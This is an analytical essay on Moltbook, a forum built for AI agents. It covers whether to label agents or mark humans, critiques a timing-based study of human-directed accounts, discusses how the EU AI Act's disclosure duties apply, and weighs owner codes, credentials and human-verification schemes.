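When most accounts are agents, marking the human accounts is more informative than labeling the agents. If 90 of 100 accounts are agents, a label raises a visitor's estimate that an account is an agent from 90 to 100 percent, while a human mark raises the estimate that an account is human from 10 to 100 percent. Marking humans also takes less work, because 10 marks are enough to identify every account. If only five of the humans are marked, 90 of the 95 unmarked accounts are agents, so a visitor who assumes that every unmarked account is an agent is still right about 95 percent of the time.

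The drawback is that errors do far more damage. If a share *a* of agents obtain a human mark by deception and a share *h* of humans have one, the share of marked accounts that are really agents is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*h*].

Suppose every human account has a mark and 5 percent of agent accounts get one too. If 20 percent of a platform's accounts are agents, about 1 percent of its marked accounts are agents. If 90 percent are agents, that share rises to about 31 percent.

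### How accounts joined Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that anyone could register an agent by pointing it at a public file of instructions. The owner then typically claimed it by posting on social media. Agents checked the site on a schedule, and owners steered them mainly through a file describing the agent's identity, interests and style.

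Moltbook treated accounts as agents by default. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script. People could post as agents by sending the site a simple web request. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes.

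The site required accounts to pass a test before posting, but according to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a person could pass it by hand or with a language model. Some researchers still assumed that the accounts were agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where only verified AI agents can post.

The average of 88 agents per owner can be misleading because most registered accounts never posted. Ning Li of Tsinghua University found 55,932 accounts that had posted by 10 February and identified 18,651 owner accounts on X, or about three posting accounts per owner.

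In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts over 61 days and found that 62.8 percent were transactions, mostly short strings of code that claimed units of a cryptocurrency. Only 3.7 percent of posting accounts took part in both transactions and conversation. A label that distinguished transaction accounts from conversational ones would be more informative than one that called them all agents.

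Moltbook's January *Terms of Service* (2026) made agents responsible for what they posted and allowed each X account to claim only one agent. Wiz's count seems inconsistent with that limit, unless most agents had no verified owner or owners used many X accounts. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook (Fortune, 2026). Days after the purchase, new terms made users fully responsible for their agents' actions and set a minimum age of 13, Digital Today reported. In late April the site counted 204,940 "human-verified" agents among 2.9 million registered, or about 7 percent.

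### What Li found

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify which accounts humans were directing from the timing of their posts. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software with a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at regular intervals, which for Moltbook were at least four hours. A person, however, can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0.

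Li classed 15.3 percent of accounts as autonomous (scores below 0.5), 54.8 percent as human-influenced (scores above 1) and 29.9 percent as ambiguous. These figures cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, which were 17.6 percent of all accounts that posted.

Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Li concludes that people were behind most of the material the press had presented as a sign of machine minds.

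The percentages vary with the data and method. Desmarais's *AI or human?* cites the first version of Li's paper, in which 27 percent of accounts followed the heartbeat and 37 percent looked human. The final version added four days of data and stopped counting comments. In that version, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2 to 47.9 percent depending on which days Li examined.

### What a posting rhythm can prove

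An agent can act alone and still post irregularly. Suppose that it wakes on a fixed schedule and has a chance *q* of deciding to post each time. Its score is then

√(1 − *q*).

An agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71, which is in Li's ambiguous group. It has to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes to score below 0.5.

One long interruption can push an agent's score above 1. Li's data span a shutdown of about 44 hours, after Wiz reported the open database. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole 14 days, except during the shutdown, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its score would be 1.02, so Li's rule would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If the shutdown gap stayed in, the method misclassified some of the steadiest agents among those that posted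 both before and after it.

Li treats the shutdown as the main test of the method. Moltbook reset every agent's access, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 percent had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9 percent overall, and Li concludes that human-directed accounts returned first. But Li also explains the high autonomous share in the following days by saying that regular agents didn't need reconnecting and returned before the humans, which contradicts the first explanation. Owners of fully autonomous agents had to reconnect them too, so the order of return shows which owners were paying attention but is weak evidence of who was writing the posts.

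Li also compares timing with the content of posts and with the owners' X profiles, and finds no association with either. Li takes this as a sign that each measure captures a different side of human influence. It also means that neither of the other two supports the timing measure, and Li acknowledges having no accounts whose true status was known.

Other studies of Moltbook add to the doubt. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of its data. It classed 99 of them as irregular, with scores well above 0.7, yet their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes and often under one, a pace no person could keep up for long. The study doesn't directly refute Li's figures, because it counted comments as well as posts, which makes rhythms less regular. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers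 ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes. That schedule allows 504 sessions a week, but each agent completed about 400, and the researchers restarted some sessions by hand after technical limits stopped them.

*Autoreflection* (2026) sensibly concludes that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, while irregular timing is only weak evidence of a human. It lists ordinary causes of irregular timing in automated accounts, such as a reply to a mention, a laptop shutting down or an owner running out of paid usage.

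The share of agents classed as human-influenced also depends greatly on the method. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied Li's upper cut-off to a different sample of about 10,700 agents and classed 20.1 percent as human-influenced. A second method, which looked for signs of a human daily schedule such as quiet nights, flagged only 8.8 percent. It defined night by US Eastern time, so it could miss owners in Asia who post by hand during their own day.

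Perfectly regular posting would prove that software does the posting, but not that the software is an AI or that no person had a part in the words. Li found four accounts that produced 32 percent of comments in the first ten days, and when two of them commented on the same post, the second typically followed the first within 12 seconds. This timing suggests a script under human control. An owner can also write a manifesto into an agent's instructions and let the agent post on schedule, and Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous.

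*Behind the Prompt* (2026) concludes that no method can determine whether a single post came from an autonomous or a human-directed agent. Timing can still support rough claims about a whole population. The evidence from Moltbook suggests that human direction was common, but it does not establish a particular percentage.

### How people behave among known agents

Some people on Moltbook posed as agents, whereas operators on ordinary networks can gain by passing agents off as human. Desmarais reports that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said he had posed as "Agent #847,291" and written one of the site's most viral posts, a manifesto announcing the end of the "age of humans". People found the manifesto alarming because they thought a machine had written it, so the default "agent" label made a joke look like evidence about AI.

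This reverses the implied authenticity effect, with people assuming that a post is machine-made because of where it appeared. It suggests that an AI label can raise interest in a post as well as lower trust in it. But one man's report can't establish how large the effect is, and nobody appears to have shown people the same manifesto under a human name and compared their reactions.

There is little controlled evidence on platforms where users know that most accounts are agents. The closest experiment is the Airbnb study, where the penalty for AI-written profiles disappeared when readers believed that AI had written all of them, but participants only read profiles. In the investment game, people learned to prefer the generous bots, but they could also choose human partners.

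SocialAI, an app in which a person's entire audience is bots, is closer to a platform where most accounts are agents. Its users chose to post to bots, so even a careful study of them would be weak evidence about people who meet agents on a general network. Such a study also couldn't isolate the effect of knowing that the accounts are bots, because there is no unlabelled version of the app for comparison.

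A better experiment would show everyone the same feed but tell some participants that 10 percent of the accounts are agents and others that 90 percent are. Within each group, half would see labels on agents and half would see marks on humans. The researchers could then count real replies to each kind of account. If people in the 90 percent group replied mostly to marked humans, the marks would be helping people find each other. If they hardly replied to anyone, knowing that most accounts were agents would probably have put them off the whole site.

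### Article 50 on a site for agents

Under the European Commission's definition, interaction requires that each side can respond to the other, so a person who only reads a site like Moltbook isn't interacting with its agents. The duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act to tell people they are dealing with an AI doesn't cover these readers. Article 50's separate duties to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest could still apply, for example to a company whose agent posts unreviewed health advice there.

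Once a person can reply, however, the agent's provider has to make sure that the person knows it is an AI. The Commission excludes exchanges between machines, but that exclusion concerns background exchanges whose outputs aren't meant to reach people. It doesn't seem to cover Moltbook, where posts are public, even if providers argue that agents there talk only to other agents. Any account there might also have a person behind it. The Commission expects agents to identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person, so an agent answering another "agent" on Moltbook should probably do so too.

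It is harder to say whether a site announced as being for agents makes the interaction "obvious", in which case no notice is needed. There is a reasonable argument that it does, because someone who signs up to a forum for AI agents should expect to find them there. The Commission accepts a similar argument for computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game, because the game makes clear that no other person can take part. Moltbook does not make that clear.

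The guidelines also weigh against applying the exception in three ways. The Commission says that knowing AI agents exist doesn't mean people recognise them in a particular conversation. It also rejects general statements such as "Services on this website use AI" as a substitute for a specific notice. Finally, it doesn't let providers rely on the exception if children or other vulnerable people may use the system without recognising it as AI, and Moltbook's terms allow 13-year-olds to join.

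The exception depends on what is obvious to a well-informed person, but someone who had read Wiz's report or Li's study would be less sure than a casual visitor that a given account was an AI. Because the exception requires almost no doubt, it probably doesn't apply on a site where people can pose as agents. The case for it would be much stronger on a site that reliably kept humans from posting, but that site would have no human posters to notify.

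None of these duties apply to a site that only hosts the agents. Article 50 also has no rule against a person posing as an AI, so it wouldn't have required Girnus to disclose anything.

### Naming the person responsible

Where nearly every account is an agent, people may learn more from knowing who owns an account than from a label saying it is an agent. If 20 accounts praise a product, it matters whether they have 20 owners or one. A site could show this without publishing anyone's name by giving each owner a code that appears on all of their agents. Readers could then see when accounts that seem to agree independently have the same owner.

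Owner codes could also have helped show who ran the four accounts that flooded Moltbook with comments. Li infers from the accounts' timing that one person ran them, but also found that their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which could point to several operators. With reliable ownership records, the platform could check directly whether the accounts shared an owner.

Those records weren't reliable in early 2026. Li found that 31 percent of the owner accounts he or she identified on X had no followers, and suggests that people had created them only for Moltbook. An owner with ten X accounts would have ten codes. Using codes therefore requires checking that each owner is a distinct person, which raises the same problems as proving that an account is human.

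Moltbook's new terms make users responsible for their agents, but this only helps an injured person if the site can find the user. Publishing names would make that easier but would also expose owners to harassment, as Hannah Kolbeck warned about Twitter's bot label. A site could instead keep names private and release them only through a legal process. It would then have to protect those records, but Wiz found about 35,000 email addresses in Moltbook's open database.

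### Showing the degree of autonomy

A label could also describe how much a person directs the account, but autonomy varies from post to post and has no clear boundary. 10a Labs describes Moltbook's agents as exercising "delegated agency", because people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and posting rules, and the agent acts within them. An agent that invents a religion unprompted is more autonomous than one whose file tells it to found one, but both might publish the same post at the same hour.

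It is easier to record what triggered a post than how autonomous the post was. Agent software could record whether a post was prompted by a scheduled run, a mention by another account or a direct instruction from the owner, and the site could show this beside the post. That would have helped readers of the manifestos, but it wouldn't reveal what the owner had already written in the agent's instructions.

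The record would also depend on owners' honesty, because OpenClaw is open-source and an owner can alter the software to report every waking as scheduled. It would be more reliable for agents that run on a large company's servers, where the company could confirm what triggered them. Without such confirmation, a label for autonomy is about as easy to fake as any other self-declaration, and owners have a reason to fake it on a site where machine-written posts attract attention.

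### Credentials for agents

A credential is a digital proof that someone else can check. The kind the European Commission suggests for agents could let a shopkeeper verify, for example, that a particular customer had authorised an agent to spend up to €200, without relying on the agent's own claim.

Credentials would also prevent the impersonation that was possible on Moltbook. The site's database held a secret token for every agent, and anyone who copied a token could post as that agent. With digital signatures, the agent keeps a secret key and the site stores only a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who copied the database couldn't sign new posts. Wiz also showed that an outsider could edit existing posts. A signature would reveal the change because it would no longer match the text.

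No credential can prove that an AI wrote a message, because an owner can type the message and have the agent sign it. Tests that only a machine can pass don't solve this, since a person can have a language model take the test and then write the post themselves. Ami Luttwak of Wiz told Nolan that there is "no definition for an authentic AI", and a credential would need one to certify authenticity. A credential can establish which agent sent a message and who authorised it, which matters more to a buyer or a bank than whether a person chose the words.

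### Proof that an account is human

The remaining option is for people to prove that they are human. They might show an identity document, take a face scan or have people already on the site vouch for them. X already asks flagged accounts to pass a test, but it doesn't mark the accounts that pass for other users to see. On a platform where most accounts are agents, a visible mark for verified humans would be the most informative of these options, but it also raises the strongest objections.

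One objection to identity checks is privacy. A person who has to show a passport before joining a discussion may stay silent about their health, employer or government. The check also creates identity records that thieves or officials may seek. Moltbook's unsecured database shows how badly a young platform can protect such material.

Defenders can reply that the platform needn't learn anyone's identity. A separate organisation could check each person once and issue a token showing only that the holder is a human who hasn't received one before. Cryptographic methods can give each site a different version of the token, so two sites can't tell that they share a user. This answers much of the worry about platforms, but someone must still do the original check. Where the government is the only trusted issuer, a dissident has good reason to avoid it even if the cryptography is sound.

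The other main objection is that some people would be excluded because they have no valid documents or suitable phone, or because face scans work less well for them. An issuer can offer other routes, such as an appointment in person or vouching by others, but each route also gives agents another way in, so few schemes could be easy for every human and still hard for every agent. If agents are 90 percent of accounts, every human has a mark, and 1 percent of agents get through, about 8 percent of marked accounts are agents. If a lenient route lets 5 percent of agents through, that share rises to 31 percent.

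People without a mark would also be worse off. If eight of ten humans have one, the other two will be among 90 unmarked agents, and visitors will assume that they are agents too. In the bargaining experiment, people whom others took for AI earned 18 percent less. The best remedy is to ask for a mark only where being human matters, such as in a vote or a bereavement group, and to let unmarked people read and post elsewhere. The site could also label unmarked accounts "not verified" instead of "agent", but most visitors will still assume that an unmarked account is an agent, since 90 of the 92 are.

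A human mark wouldn't prove that a person wrote a given post, because its holder could let an agent run the account. Its main use may be to limit how many marked accounts each person can have. If the limit were one, Moltbook's 17,000 owners could have had at most 17,000 marked accounts, however many agents they registered. The number of marked accounts would then be a rough count of people, unlike the site's figure of 1.5 million agents.
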